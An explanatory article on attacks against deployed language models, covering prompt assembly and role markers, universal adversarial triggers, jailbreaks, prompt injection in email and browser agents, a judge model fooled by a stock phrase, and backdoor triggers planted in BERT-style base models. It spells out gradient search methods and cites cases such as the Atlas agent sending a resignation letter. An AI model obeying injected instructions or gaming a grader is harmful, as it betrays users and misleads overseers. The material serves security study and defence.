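# Jailbreaks, universal triggers and prompt injection in deployed language models

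## How a prompt turns a language model into a product

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and produces a likely continuation of it. Many products, including customer-service bots, coding assistants and mail summarisers, run on a general model that another company trained. The product's developer writes instructions in ordinary language, and the software places them ahead of whatever the customer types. Building a product this way, instead of training a separate model for the task, is called prompt-based deployment. It is cheap, and a developer can change what the product does by editing the instructions. But the model receives those instructions as text, alongside all the other text the product handles, so anyone who can add to the prompt may be able to redirect the product. Researchers distinguish three forms of this manipulation: universal triggers, jailbreaks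 and prompt injection. Understanding them requires knowing how developers assemble a prompt and what training has taught the model to do with it.

### Tokens, prediction and training

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024), in *Neural Exec*, define as the smallest units of text that a model processes. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Every token has a number in the model's vocabulary, and the model receives only the row of numbers. From that row it computes, for each token in the vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the row and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that means "stop". The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product of single steps:

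P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

If the software always picks the most likely token, the same prompt gives nearly the same reply each time. Many products instead pick each token at random, weighted by its probability, so the same prompt can give a harmless reply nine times and a bad one the tenth.

The row has a maximum length, the context window. According to OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, the software shortens a ChatGPT conversation that outgrows this limit, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was removed. The model can use only what is in the window and what training left in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

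A model trained only to continue web text might follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Instruction tuning trains the model further on requests paired with good replies, which makes an answer the likely continuation of a request. OpenAI tuned its models on text laid out as conversations, in which the model writes only the assistant's part.

Refusal training works the same way, using examples in which the right reply to a harmful request is to decline. It makes harmful answers less likely but does not remove the model's ability to give them. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, gave Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, 50 undisguised harmful requests, each a hundred times. For half of the requests, a second model grading the replies found at least one successful harmful answer. A model this old and small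 is a poor guide to how often current products refuse, but in any system that draws its replies at random, usually refusing a request is different from being unable to answer it.

### One email assistant, as the model receives it

Suppose a developer sells an assistant that summarises a user's email. The developer writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, which are placed ahead of the user's text. These can be very short. *EmailBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on office mail, used a 148-token prompt that told the model it manages Microsoft Outlook, listed the kinds of tools it had and warned it never to make up information. Our developer's prompt asks only for a summary, in at most three sentences, of any message the user names. The user asks what the landlord wants in the latest message. The landlord has written that an engineer will inspect the boiler on Thursday and has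 asked for a reply by Tuesday.

The developer's software joins these pieces with a prompt template, which is fixed wording with empty slots. Pasquini and colleagues call the fixed wording the instruction segments and the slot contents the data segments. In a simple summariser, the landlord's email fills a slot just below the user's question, in the same message. OpenAI's Model Spec allows for this when it describes the user role as, among other things, a "catch-all for data we want to provide to the model".

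The model's maker sets a second template, the chat template, which then marks where each message starts and whose it is. OpenAI's (2025) guide documents one example, the harmony response format, which the company used to train its downloadable gpt-oss models. A special token opens each message, a short header names the role, another special token marks the start of the content and a closing token ends the message. For the email assistant, the result is one unbroken sequence. It starts with an opening marker, the developer's role, the instructions and a closing marker. The user's question and the landlord's email follow in the same kind of frame. The sequence ends with an opening marker and the assistant's role, and the model continues from there by writing the summary.

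These role markers are tokens like the others, with numbers in the same vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as reserved entries that carry structure where ordinary tokens carry language. Nothing in a marker gives it authority by itself. Different model families write the same role with entirely different markers, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records, and each family responds to its own because it met them in training; OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly in any other format. The harmony guide also gives the ranking that the model should apply when instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. (In this scheme the "system" message holds such things as the date and the model's identity, and what most people call the system prompt goes under "developer".)

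Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that much of a role marker's authority comes from the single learned vector that represents it inside the model, and that instruction tuning strengthens the preference for genuine markers. But in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found across several models that a text's style outweighed its marker when the two disagreed. They trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity which role's markers enclosed a text. In one conversation about gardening, passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85 per cent for the reasoning role with the right markers in place and 83 per cent after the researchers removed every marker, so style alone was enough for the classifiers to identify the role.

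A marker is therefore a strong hint about who is speaking, and the model weighs it with other hints. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says that current models do not enforce a boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying that internally "there is only ever 'next token'".

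### Who can write to the prompt

The developer writes the system prompt and the template, and so has more control than anyone else outside the company that made the model. A dishonest developer could tell the model to favour an advertiser in its summaries, and the user would probably never see the instruction. A developer might also want output that the model's maker forbids. OpenAI's Model Spec addresses this by placing its root-level rules above any developer instructions.

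The user writes the request. Most users want their mail summarised, but some may want the model to draft a threatening letter, disclose the system prompt, or do unrelated work at the developer's expense.

The landlord, or anyone else who knows the user's address, can also send the model text through an email. This text is untrusted, meaning that the model reads it but should not follow instructions in it. The sender needs no account with the developer, and could cause the assistant to leave a deadline out of a summary or present a fraud as legitimate. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. Each message carried a password-protected attachment to fool the human recipient, along with concealed instructions that could make an assistant present the email as legitimate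 or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. *HTML payload hijacks email summarizer* reports a laboratory test by another security company, Forcepoint. Ten summaries of an honest email all gave the correct deadline. After the researchers added a hidden instruction, all ten summaries gave a different date and a sum of money that no honest summary had contained. Forcepoint used a summariser that it knew to be vulnerable, so the test shows that the attack can work but does not estimate how often it does.

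OpenAI's Model Spec gives text of this kind "No Authority", along with tool output and anything in quotation marks, but a user can delegate authority to it. For example, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) includes a sample request that tells the assistant to answer an email with whatever information the sender wants, drawn from the user's recent mail. The sender's text then properly determines what the assistant looks up and sends. Telling the assistant to ignore all requests in emails would break this feature, but a dishonest sender can exploit it just by asking for slightly more than the user would have agreed to.

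### When the assistant can act

So far the worst outcome is a false summary, which a person may still doubt. With tools, the model can act before a person checks its output. A tool is a program that the model can call, such as one that searches the mailbox or sends a message, and the developer lists the available tools in the prompt. The model still only produces tokens, so to call a tool it writes a message addressed to that tool, with the details in a fixed format. The developer's software recognises the format, runs the program and appends the result to the row of tokens as a new message. Then the model runs again. In *EmailBench*, this loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool, and the software takes that reply as the final answer.

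If the model had tools, the landlord's email would arrive as a search result, in a message with the lowest-ranking role. The model may then write another tool call. If the email has steered it into calling the sending tool, the software sends the mail from the user's account, with the user's permissions and without any malfunction in the mail system.

OpenAI tested Atlas, a browser whose agent clicks and types for the user, with an automated attacker it had built. The attacker planted an email in a test inbox with hidden instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive (The Decoder, *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*). The user wanted an out-of-office reply, but the agent found the email while scanning the inbox and sent the resignation instead (eWeek, *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*). OpenAI then trained an update against attacks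 of this type. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI concedes that an agent becomes a "higher-value target" as it gets more done.

### Access, transfer and success rates

An attacker's options depend on how much of the system they can see. With white-box access, they can read the model's weights and gradients. Gradients measure how much a small change in the input would raise or lower the probability of a chosen output, so an attacker can use them to search automatically for text that has a particular effect. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant often can't even see the outputs, because the assistant shows its summary only to the user.

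Attackers without white-box access to their target can build an attack on a model that anyone can download and hope it also works on the target. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was made for. Pasquini and colleagues, for instance, built their attacks with full access to open models, then tested them on models they treated as closed.

The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Published figures are often impossible to compare because researchers disagree about what counts as an attempt. Many papers count each goal as one attempt, allow up to K tries at it, and record a success if any try works. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, p is 1 per cent, so the same attack on the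 same model has a success rate of 1 per cent with one try and about 60 per cent with ninety. Which figure matters depends on the attacker. A spammer who sends one message to each of a million inboxes cares about the rate per message, while someone after a particular executive's mail can keep trying and cares about the chance that any try works.

An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on how replies are judged. For one family of attacks, Nguyen and colleagues measured a success rate of 96.0 per cent when they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7 per cent when a model graded whether the reply was specific and convincing. Of 50 replies they read from one target model, 31 merely repeated the request in English. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken careless comparisons to a drug trial that sets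 three-year survival under the old treatment against two-year survival under the new. They say two rates should be compared only if both estimate quantities worth comparing and the measurements are valid.

In a public experiment described in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) invited strangers to email an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and make it leak a secret file. Over 2,000 people sent more than 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. Because every email had the same goal, the result can be counted as zero successes in more than 6,000 attempts or as zero in one. The emails were not independent attempts of equal strength, so the result does not justify concluding that the true success rate per email is very likely below 0.05 per cent. One person sent twenty variations in four minutes, and for part of the experiment the assistant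 handled emails in batches, so an obvious attack at the start of a batch made it more suspicious of the rest.

### Three ways to misuse the assistant

A universal trigger is a short string that pushes a model towards a chosen output when added to almost any input. For example, a spammer could paste the same string at the end of emails on any subject, and an email assistant would call each one urgent. Attackers usually find such strings by automatic search.

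A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. For example, an assistant that would refuse a plain request for a threatening letter might write one if the user words the request differently.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. The landlord's email would be an example if a hidden note in it made the assistant's summary tell the tenant to pay the rent into a new account. The note's request may be harmless by the standards of refusal training, which is roughly how injection differs from jailbreaking, although a single text can do both.

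## Universal triggers that redirect a model on any input

A spammer who wants an email assistant to wrongly label a message urgent can reword the message until it does. Researchers call the reworded message an adversarial example, an input altered to make a model err. The rewording works only for that message, so the spammer has to start again with the next one. A universal trigger is meant to work on any input, so the spammer has to find it only once, and others can copy it without access to the model.

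In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) brought this idea to language from computer vision, where researchers had already found single patterns of pixels that fooled a classifier on many images. The models they attacked are all long obsolete, and the largest was a version of GPT-2 with 345 million weights and no refusal training. The paper's success rates are therefore a poor guide to current products, but later researchers, including those who use gradients to find jailbreak suffixes, built on its objective and search method.

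### What the attacker is trying to minimise

"Universal" means that the attacker fixes the string before seeing the input. It does not mean that the string works every time, and a trigger that fools a model on seven inputs out of ten still counts. The attacker wants the string that does best on average, which Wallace and colleagues wrote as an optimisation problem:

best trigger = the t that minimises E[ L(y, f(t; x)) ], with x drawn from the dataset

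Here *x* is an ordinary input such as a film review, *t* is the trigger, *t; x* is the two joined together, *f* is the model and *y* is the output the attacker wants. *L* is the loss, which falls as the model gives *y* a higher probability, and *E* is the average over inputs. An adversarial example has only one *x*, so no average is needed.

For a classifier, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the target label y. With two reviews, one candidate trigger might give y a probability of 0.99 on the first and 0.2 on the second, so its losses are 0.01 and 1.61, with an average of 0.81. Another might give 0.6 on both, for an average loss of 0.51. The search selects the second trigger because its average loss is lower. If there are only two labels, the classifier predicts y whenever its probability is above 0.5, so the second trigger flips both reviews and the first flips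 only one. Averaging therefore favours strings that work moderately well on all inputs over strings that work very well on a few.

The researchers could not average over every possible review, so they searched for triggers on one set of examples and reported results on others that the search had not used.

### Finding the trigger

Words are discrete, so an attacker can't change them by small amounts as they can with pixels. Trying every combination is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word sequences. Wallace and colleagues adapted an earlier method, HotFlip, which uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement words are worth trying. The search requires white-box access to the model, but using the resulting trigger does not.

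The search starts with a trigger made of repeated filler words and joins it to a batch of inputs. A model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. After running the model on the batch, the attacker computes the gradient at each position of the trigger, which gives the direction in which changing that embedding would raise the average loss fastest. Every word in the vocabulary then gets a score as a possible replacement:

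score = (candidate's embedding − current embedding) · gradient

The bracketed term is the displacement, or how far and in which direction the embedding would move. Multiplying it by the gradient, number by number, and adding up the results gives a linear approximation of the change in loss, which assumes that the slope stays constant all the way to the new word. The word with the most negative score has the largest predicted fall in loss.

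With embeddings of just two numbers, one replacement can be worked by hand. Let the gradient be (2, −1), and let three candidate words have these displacements:

- (−1, 0) scores (−1 × 2) + (0 × −1) = −2
- (0, 1) scores (0 × 2) + (1 × −1) = −1
- (−1, 1) scores (−1 × 2) + (1 × −1) = −3

The search chooses the third word. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Scoring the whole vocabulary this way took less computation than running any of the attacked models once.

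The scores are estimates and can be badly wrong, because a candidate word may be far from the current one, where the slope is different. So the search keeps a shortlist of the best-scoring candidates and measures the actual loss with each of them in place. If the third word above lowered the loss by 0.5 and the first by 1.2, the search would prefer the first after all.

A beam search then chooses words from the shortlists, working through the trigger from left to right and keeping several of the best versions at each position instead of one. It keeps several because the second-best word for the first position may combine better with later words. After the last position, the process repeats with new inputs until the trigger stops changing. Beam search made little difference in the classification tasks but helped substantially in question answering.

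Searches from different random starting points ended with similar losses. A vulnerable model therefore has many effective triggers, and blocking one published string leaves the others available.

### Results on four tasks

The sentiment task was to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Wallace and colleagues excluded words that express sentiment from the search, because putting an insult before a favourable review arguably makes the review less favourable. Three added words cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent, and a different three cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6 to 23.6 per cent. Longer triggers worked better but are easier to notice. On positive reviews, accuracy fell to 46 per cent with a one-word trigger and 13 per cent with a ten-word trigger.

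In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" entails "A man is making music". Adding one word before the second sentence cut accuracy on entailment pairs from about 89 per cent to near zero. With the most effective word, one model labelled 99.43 per cent of these pairs as contradictions. Accuracy on actual contradictions fell much less, with average losses of 8 to 19 percentage points across three models.

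The question-answering models read a passage and a question, then picked a span of the passage as the answer. The attacker chose a false answer in advance, such as a city for "where" questions, and the search found words to put around it. The attacker then put the whole string at the front of every passage. An attack counted as a success only if the model's answer exactly matched the planted one. On the model used for the search, the success rate was 31.6 per cent for "why" questions and between 44 and 48 per cent for "who", "when" and "where". The abstract's higher figure of 72 per cent for "why" is for a shortened trigger that the researchers tuned by querying a different model. Replacing the planted answer without changing the words around it worked about as well, and sometimes better, so an attacker could reuse those words for other false answers. The researchers had in mind someone editing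 a web page that a search engine or home assistant reads, which resembles indirect prompt injection.

Because GPT-2 writes free text, no fixed string can make it give one exact reply to every prompt, so the researchers searched for a trigger that raised the probability of a set of racist statements. Thirty handwritten statements were enough, and the search worked about as well without user inputs. They then generated 100 samples from the trigger alone and labelled 63 per cent explicitly racist. The same trigger gave 58 per cent on a GPT-2 model three times the size. The trigger contained the name of a racial group, but that word by itself produced explicit racism in only 2 per cent of samples. The labelling involved judgement, and there is an error somewhere in the smaller model's results, because each sample was supposed to get one of four labels but the published shares add up to 110 per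 cent.

### Universal is not the same as transferable

The success on the larger GPT-2 is an example of transfer, which is separate from universality. A trigger can work on nearly any input to one model and fail entirely on another. Transfer varied widely in the 2019 experiments. One natural language inference model lost almost all its accuracy on entailment pairs even though it was not used in the search, while the "who" trigger's success rate fell from 48.3 per cent on its original question-answering model to 4.2 per cent on another.

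Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that later triggers aimed at safety training transferred inconsistently among 13 open models, sometimes failing even between two sizes of the same model. The title refers to this transfer between models. On the more vulnerable models, most triggers also worked on new kinds of request, which supports universality across inputs.

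### Why the triggers worked

Wallace and colleagues suspected that the triggers exploited shortcuts in the training data. The second sentences in the inference dataset contain what researchers call artefacts: particular words turn up far more often with one label than with the others, so a model can often guess the label without comparing the two sentences. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures this kind of association:

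PMI(word, label) = log [ P(word and label) / (P(word) × P(label)) ]

If a word appears in 1 per cent of examples, and a third of all examples are labelled contradictions, the word and the label would occur together by chance in 0.33 per cent of examples. If they actually occur together in 0.9 per cent, the ratio is 2.7 and the PMI is about 1, where zero would mean no association.

The researchers ranked every word in the dataset by its PMI with each label. All ten trigger words they listed for contradiction ranked above the 97th percentile, and the most effective one ranked first. Because this is only a correlation, they also chose words with very high PMI for contradiction, without using gradient search, and placed them before the second sentence of entailment pairs. Three such words cut one model's accuracy to 2.26, 1.45 and 3.77 per cent. Dataset statistics were enough to build an attack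 nearly as strong as the one found by gradient search, which is good evidence that the artefacts caused the failure.

The artefacts may also explain why it was hard to make models mistake contradictions for entailments. Models tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger cannot match the words of every first sentence, so it cannot exploit this tendency. The researchers suspected this explanation but did not test it.

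In question answering, they looked at the words that usually appear within four tokens of a correct answer. Some trigger words fitted the theory well. "Because", for instance, has the strongest association of any word with the text just before answers to "why" questions. But other words in the triggers never appear near answers of the relevant type. The reverse test also went poorly, as these success rates on the original model show (all in per cent):

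| Question | Planted answer alone | Answer with high-PMI words | Answer with searched words | Searched trigger, question cut to one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6 | 0.0 | 31.6 | 96.0 |
| Who | 13.8 | 25.5 | 48.3 | 100 |
| When | 28.6 | 29.1 | 44.0 | 100 |
| Where | 16.9 | 19.9 | 46.7 | 100 |

The high-PMI column shows the best of twenty attempts, which barely improves on inserting the answer alone, except on "who" questions. Simple word associations therefore explain little of the searched triggers' effectiveness.

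The last column tests another explanation, answer-type matching. The researchers cut each question down to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?". The models then almost always chose the planted answer, because it was the date, person or place that the question word called for. This shows a strong bias towards answers of the right type, but the test also removes everything else in the question that could have pointed to the correct answer. With whole questions, the triggers failed more than half the time. Type matching does not explain why they succeeded on some passages and failed on others, or why some surrounding words worked better than others. Word order also mattered, most of all for "why" questions, where shuffling the surrounding words cut the average success rate from 31.6 to 1.7 per cent. The question-answering tests therefore reveal a weakness that the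 triggers used, but they explain less than the inference tests, which come close to a full explanation.

Neither test covered GPT-2. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) proposed a geometric explanation in which a trigger approximates the kind of text it was optimised to produce. They averaged GPT-2's final-layer vectors for several groups of sentences and compared distances. The racist trigger lay close to racist text, including text not used to find the trigger, and further from favourable sentences about racial groups.

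Triggers aimed at anti-vaccination and flat-earth text complicate the account, because they also lay close to sentences arguing the opposite. The model sometimes responded to them by writing in favour of vaccination or against the flat earth. In those cases the trigger seems to have captured the topic without the opinion. The closeness could also be a result of a trigger's success instead of its cause, since a model that is about to write racist text may well be in an internal state similar to the one racist text produces. Moving a trigger's vector away from the racist cluster and checking whether its effect disappeared would help to separate the two explanations, but the study's evidence consists of measured distances.

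### Triggers that read like English

Most of the 2019 triggers were gibberish, so they are easy to spot. The words in the sentiment trigger had an average frequency of 14 in the film-review data, against 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews, so even a crude filter for unnatural text could catch it. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, tried to make triggers look natural. They used a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into an English-like phrase, and used the gradient to adjust those numbers instead of swapping words directly. They limited how far the numbers could move to keep the output close to normal English. They then chose among many candidates based on both the damage to the classifier and how natural the phrase was, as scored by GPT-2.

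The table gives the accuracy that remained on film reviews, in per cent, under their fluent triggers and under the original unconstrained search:

| Words in trigger | Positive reviews, unconstrained | Positive reviews, fluent | Negative reviews, unconstrained | Negative reviews, fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 89.0 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| 3 | 18.9 | 43.0 | 9.1 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 10.7 | 25.9 | 5.3 | 17.1 |
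| 8 | 15.5 | 27.0 | 2.9 | 8.6 |

Fluent triggers were less effective than unconstrained ones at every length, but adding words made up part of the loss. On negative reviews, eight fluent words did slightly more damage than three unconstrained ones. Among 256 fluent eight-word candidates, Song and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.08) between the classifier's remaining accuracy and unnaturalness as measured by GPT-2, and concluded that there is no inherent trade-off. That conclusion goes a little too far, because all the candidates came from a generator already restricted to English-like phrases. The correlation therefore doesn't measure how much effectiveness is lost to the restriction itself, which the table shows.

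Fluent triggers were stealthier than unconstrained ones but still looked less natural than genuine text. In direct comparisons, human raters judged the fluent trigger more natural 78 per cent of the time, or 61 per cent when the triggers were attached to ordinary text. When rating texts one at a time, they called 44 per cent of the fluent attacks natural, compared with 23 per cent of the unconstrained attacks and 83 per cent of the genuine texts. The raters earned one cent per judgement, so they probably did not read very carefully, and a suspicious reader might detect more of the attacks.

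As a control, Song and colleagues also drew 256 random strings of words, without using gradients, and kept whichever did the most damage. On entailment pairs, the best random strings cut accuracy to between 0 and 0.36 per cent, about as low as any search could get it. On film reviews, they did far less damage than the strings found by the original search. The near-zero accuracy on entailment therefore reflects the fragility of those models more than the power of the search, and the film review results are the better test of what gradients add.

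### When the added text changes the right answer

Fluent triggers can change the correct answer because they have meaning, a problem that gibberish mostly avoids. One fluent trigger for entailment pairs was a short clause saying that a man had gone to prison. When this clause is added before "A man is making music", a first sentence about a guitarist no longer entails the combined second sentence. A model that stops predicting entailment is then correct, but the experiment records an error. Such cases probably account for some of the damage credited to fluent inference triggers.

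In *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), triggers chosen only to fool a fact-checking model lowered its F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) by 0.264. Effective triggers were harder to find and did less damage when they also had to preserve each claim's meaning.

The same issue affects a more recent attempt at natural triggers. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, kept the original gradient search but allowed only word sequences that followed common grammatical patterns, such as adverb, adjective, noun. They also penalised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Their best three-word triggers cut accuracy from 91 to 4 per cent on positive film reviews and from 89 to 12 per cent on negative ones. In their own runs, the unconstrained search cut accuracy to 9 per cent on both,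 so requiring fluency appeared to weaken the triggers only slightly or even strengthen them.

However, they allowed sentiment words, and their triggers are open abuse or lavish praise. Repeating a common negative word three times cut accuracy on positive reviews to 38 per cent, and the best of a set of randomly drawn triggers cut it to 11 per cent. A human reader might also hesitate over how to label a favourable review that opens with a burst of abuse. The study included no human ratings either, so it is unclear whether people would find these triggers any less conspicuous. Its results are not comparable with the 2019 figures or with those of Song and colleagues, because both of those studies excluded sentiment words.

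The group also retrained the classifier on its own triggers for a hundred rounds. Accuracy on attacked negative reviews rose from 3 to 49 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary reviews.

### Universal triggers on newer models

Fixed strings can also mislead larger models that follow instructions. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added ordinary, unrelated sentences to mathematics problems. They used an automated attacker to find additions that made a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, give wrong answers, then picked three that did not depend on the problem: a remark about saving money, a piece of trivia and a question suggesting a wrong number. On 225 problems, these raised the error rate of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 from 1.5 to 4.5 per cent, and a smaller model trained on R1's outputs reached 8 per cent.

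The tripling overstates the effect of any single sentence, because the combined rate counts a problem as a success for the attacker if any of the three sentences worked. This inflates the rate just as allowing several tries would. Individually, the sentences multiplied R1's errors by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0, so one of them had no measurable effect. R1 still got more than 95 per cent of these problems right. However, the sentences leave the correct answer unchanged, and they are fluent, so a filter for strange text would have nothing to detect.

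Models that grade other models' answers proved much easier to fool. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the weakness by accident when a training run collapsed. The model being trained had learned to submit only a stock phrase of the kind that opens a worked solution, and the judge kept marking it correct despite having the reference answer. Here the trigger replaces the answer instead of being added to it, but the same few characters work across many questions. On one set of general questions, the most effective of ten such responses was marked correct 80 per cent of the time by the open model Llama 3 70B, 29 per cent by GPT-4o and 4 per cent by Claude 4. Training a judge on 20,000 examples of empty openings, all labelled wrong, brought the rate close to zero, even for phrases that were not in the training examples.

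The most direct evidence about a current product comes from *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026), which tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each of a developer's answer options and writes no text. The researchers had only black-box access and used the returned probabilities to search for a single short suffix for each of nine datasets, using ten documents per dataset. They barred words related to the subject of each question so that the suffix could not change the right answer, and they left film reviews out of their totals because this safeguard does not work for sentiment. The suffixes reversed 114 of 264 correct, confident decisions (43 per cent) on documents outside the search, while a neutral note of the same kind reversed none.

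Plain commands to give the wrong answer failed in all 10,240 paired tests on the same model, but trigger suffixes that were not commands still worked. These suffixes depended on particular words in a particular order, and altered versions reversed at most 4 per cent of decisions.

Jev also differs from the classifiers of 2019 because one model serves many tasks, each defined by the developer's question. A trigger can therefore be universal across tasks as well as inputs. Liu and colleagues found one suffix while asking whether scientific papers were about computer science. It reversed 90 to 100 per cent of decisions on five other datasets, including one where the question was whether news stories were about sport. That was the extreme case. Suffixes reversed an average of 18 per cent of decisions over all 72 pairings with datasets they were not made for.

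## Triggers against models adapted by prompts

Jev's way of defining each task through a prompt has a forerunner in prompt-based learning, which researchers studied between about 2020 and 2022. The models were mostly masked language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, trained to fill in blanks in text. The conventional way to turn one into a classifier was fine-tuning, which adds a new output layer for the labels and trains the whole model on labelled examples. Prompt-based learning instead recasts the task as filling a blank. To classify a film review, the developer puts it in a template that ends "It was ___." and assigns a few possible fillers to each label. The probability of a label is the sum over its words:

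P(label | review) = Σ P(blank = w | template with review), over the words w assigned to the label

If the model gives "great" 0.20, "good" 0.10, "bad" 0.06 and "awful" 0.02, the positive words total 0.30 and the negative words 0.08, so the classifier labels the review positive. Some versions of the method leave the model's weights unchanged, while others retrain all of them on only a few dozen examples.

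### Searching for a helpful prompt

The wording of the template matters a great deal, and people are not very good at choosing it. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, automated the choice with a variant of the search that Wallace and colleagues had used for hostile triggers. Only the goal is different:

- hostile trigger: choose t to raise the average P(attacker's label | x, t)
- helpful prompt: choose t to raise the average P(correct label | x, t)

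With the weights frozen, the prompts found this way brought RoBERTa-large to 91.4 per cent accuracy on film reviews, against 85.2 per cent for a handwritten template and 96.7 per cent for a conventionally fine-tuned RoBERTa. BERT's accuracy rose more, from 63.2 to 82.3 per cent. The method needs labelled examples. On two datasets testing paraphrase and entailment, it did little better than chance.

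The best prompt for RoBERTa placed the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. A developer could not tell from reading that string whether it would help the model, harm it or do nothing.

Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of words. They put a short run of "virtual tokens" ahead of the input, each of which is a set of numbers at every layer of the model, and adjusted those numbers by ordinary training:

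maximise Σ log P(yᵢ | prefix, x, y before i), changing only the prefix

Here x is the input and y the desired output. Numbers can change by small amounts, so no word-by-word search is needed. On the task of describing data tables in English, a prefix with 0.1 per cent as many parameters as the model did about as well as fine-tuning all of GPT-2. On summarisation, a prefix of that size did somewhat worse than full fine-tuning. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey, calls prompts of this general kind continuous or soft prompts. An attacker who can only send text cannot enter one, because its vectors need not match any real token, but whoever supplies a product's files can. (Developers can also train such prefixes as a defence.)

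### Triggers made before the task exists

If a search on a model can find both helpful and harmful strings, an attacker might run it on a public base model and use the results against classifiers that other people build from it later. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*. Their attacker had the base model and some plain text, but did not know the later task, its data or its template.

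To find triggers, they hid words in Wikipedia sentences and searched for short strings that made RoBERTa-large worst at guessing them:

minimise over t: average log P(correct hidden word | sentence, t)

To plant triggers, they trained the base model further, so that each of six rare tokens forced the model's internal vector at the blank to a fixed value:

total loss = ordinary blank-filling loss + average distance between the vector at the blank and the trigger's assigned vector

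The attacker can't know which label each vector will get, so Xu and colleagues chose vectors that were either opposite or at right angles to one another. If later training puts one vector on the "genuine" side of a boundary, its opposite will probably fall on the "fake" side.

They then built classifiers for six datasets, using 16 labelled examples per class, or 64 for fake reviews and fake news. Each dataset had four templates, two that added wording and two that only joined the text to the blank. Each attempt used one correctly classified text and succeeded if any trigger in the set changed the label. The table gives average success rates in per cent. The random and found triggers are five tokens long, and the found triggers are the set matched to the blank's position.

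| Dataset | Random words | Found triggers | Planted triggers | Found on RoBERTa, used on BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 17.7 | 36.0 | 99.7 | 38.3 |
| Fake news | 12.8 | 61.8 | 99.8 | 47.7 |
| Hate speech | 29.2 | 51.1 | 99.6 | 47.6 |
| IMDB film reviews | 8.1 | 43.7 | 98.1 | 18.6 |
| SST film reviews | 33.0 | 62.6 | 99.9 | 49.4 |
| News topics | 5.6 | 43.9 | 100 | 45.9 |
| Average | 17.7 | 49.9 | 99.5 | 41.3 |

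The random-word column matters because three arbitrary strings would achieve about a third of the found triggers' success rate. The planted set also had six tries per text, compared with three for the found set, but that can hardly explain a gap of 50 points.

The success of found triggers varied widely between templates. On news topics the standard deviation was 38.3 points around a mean of 43.9, so the same triggers must have worked on most texts under some templates and on few under others. An attacker who doesn't know the template therefore can't predict how well a found trigger will work, whereas planted triggers worked almost regardless of the template. Written templates were less vulnerable to found triggers than bare templates.

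### Does adaptation by prompt preserve the weakness?

Xu and colleagues argue that a prompt-adapted model stays so close to its base model that it keeps the base model's weaknesses. Their main evidence is that the best triggers they found on the base model succeeded only 9.3 per cent of the time on average against conventionally fine-tuned classifiers, compared with 7.0 per cent for random words. More labelled examples also weakened the found triggers in prompt-adapted models, as expected if training gradually overwrites what the base model learned, though planted triggers still worked with 128 examples per class.

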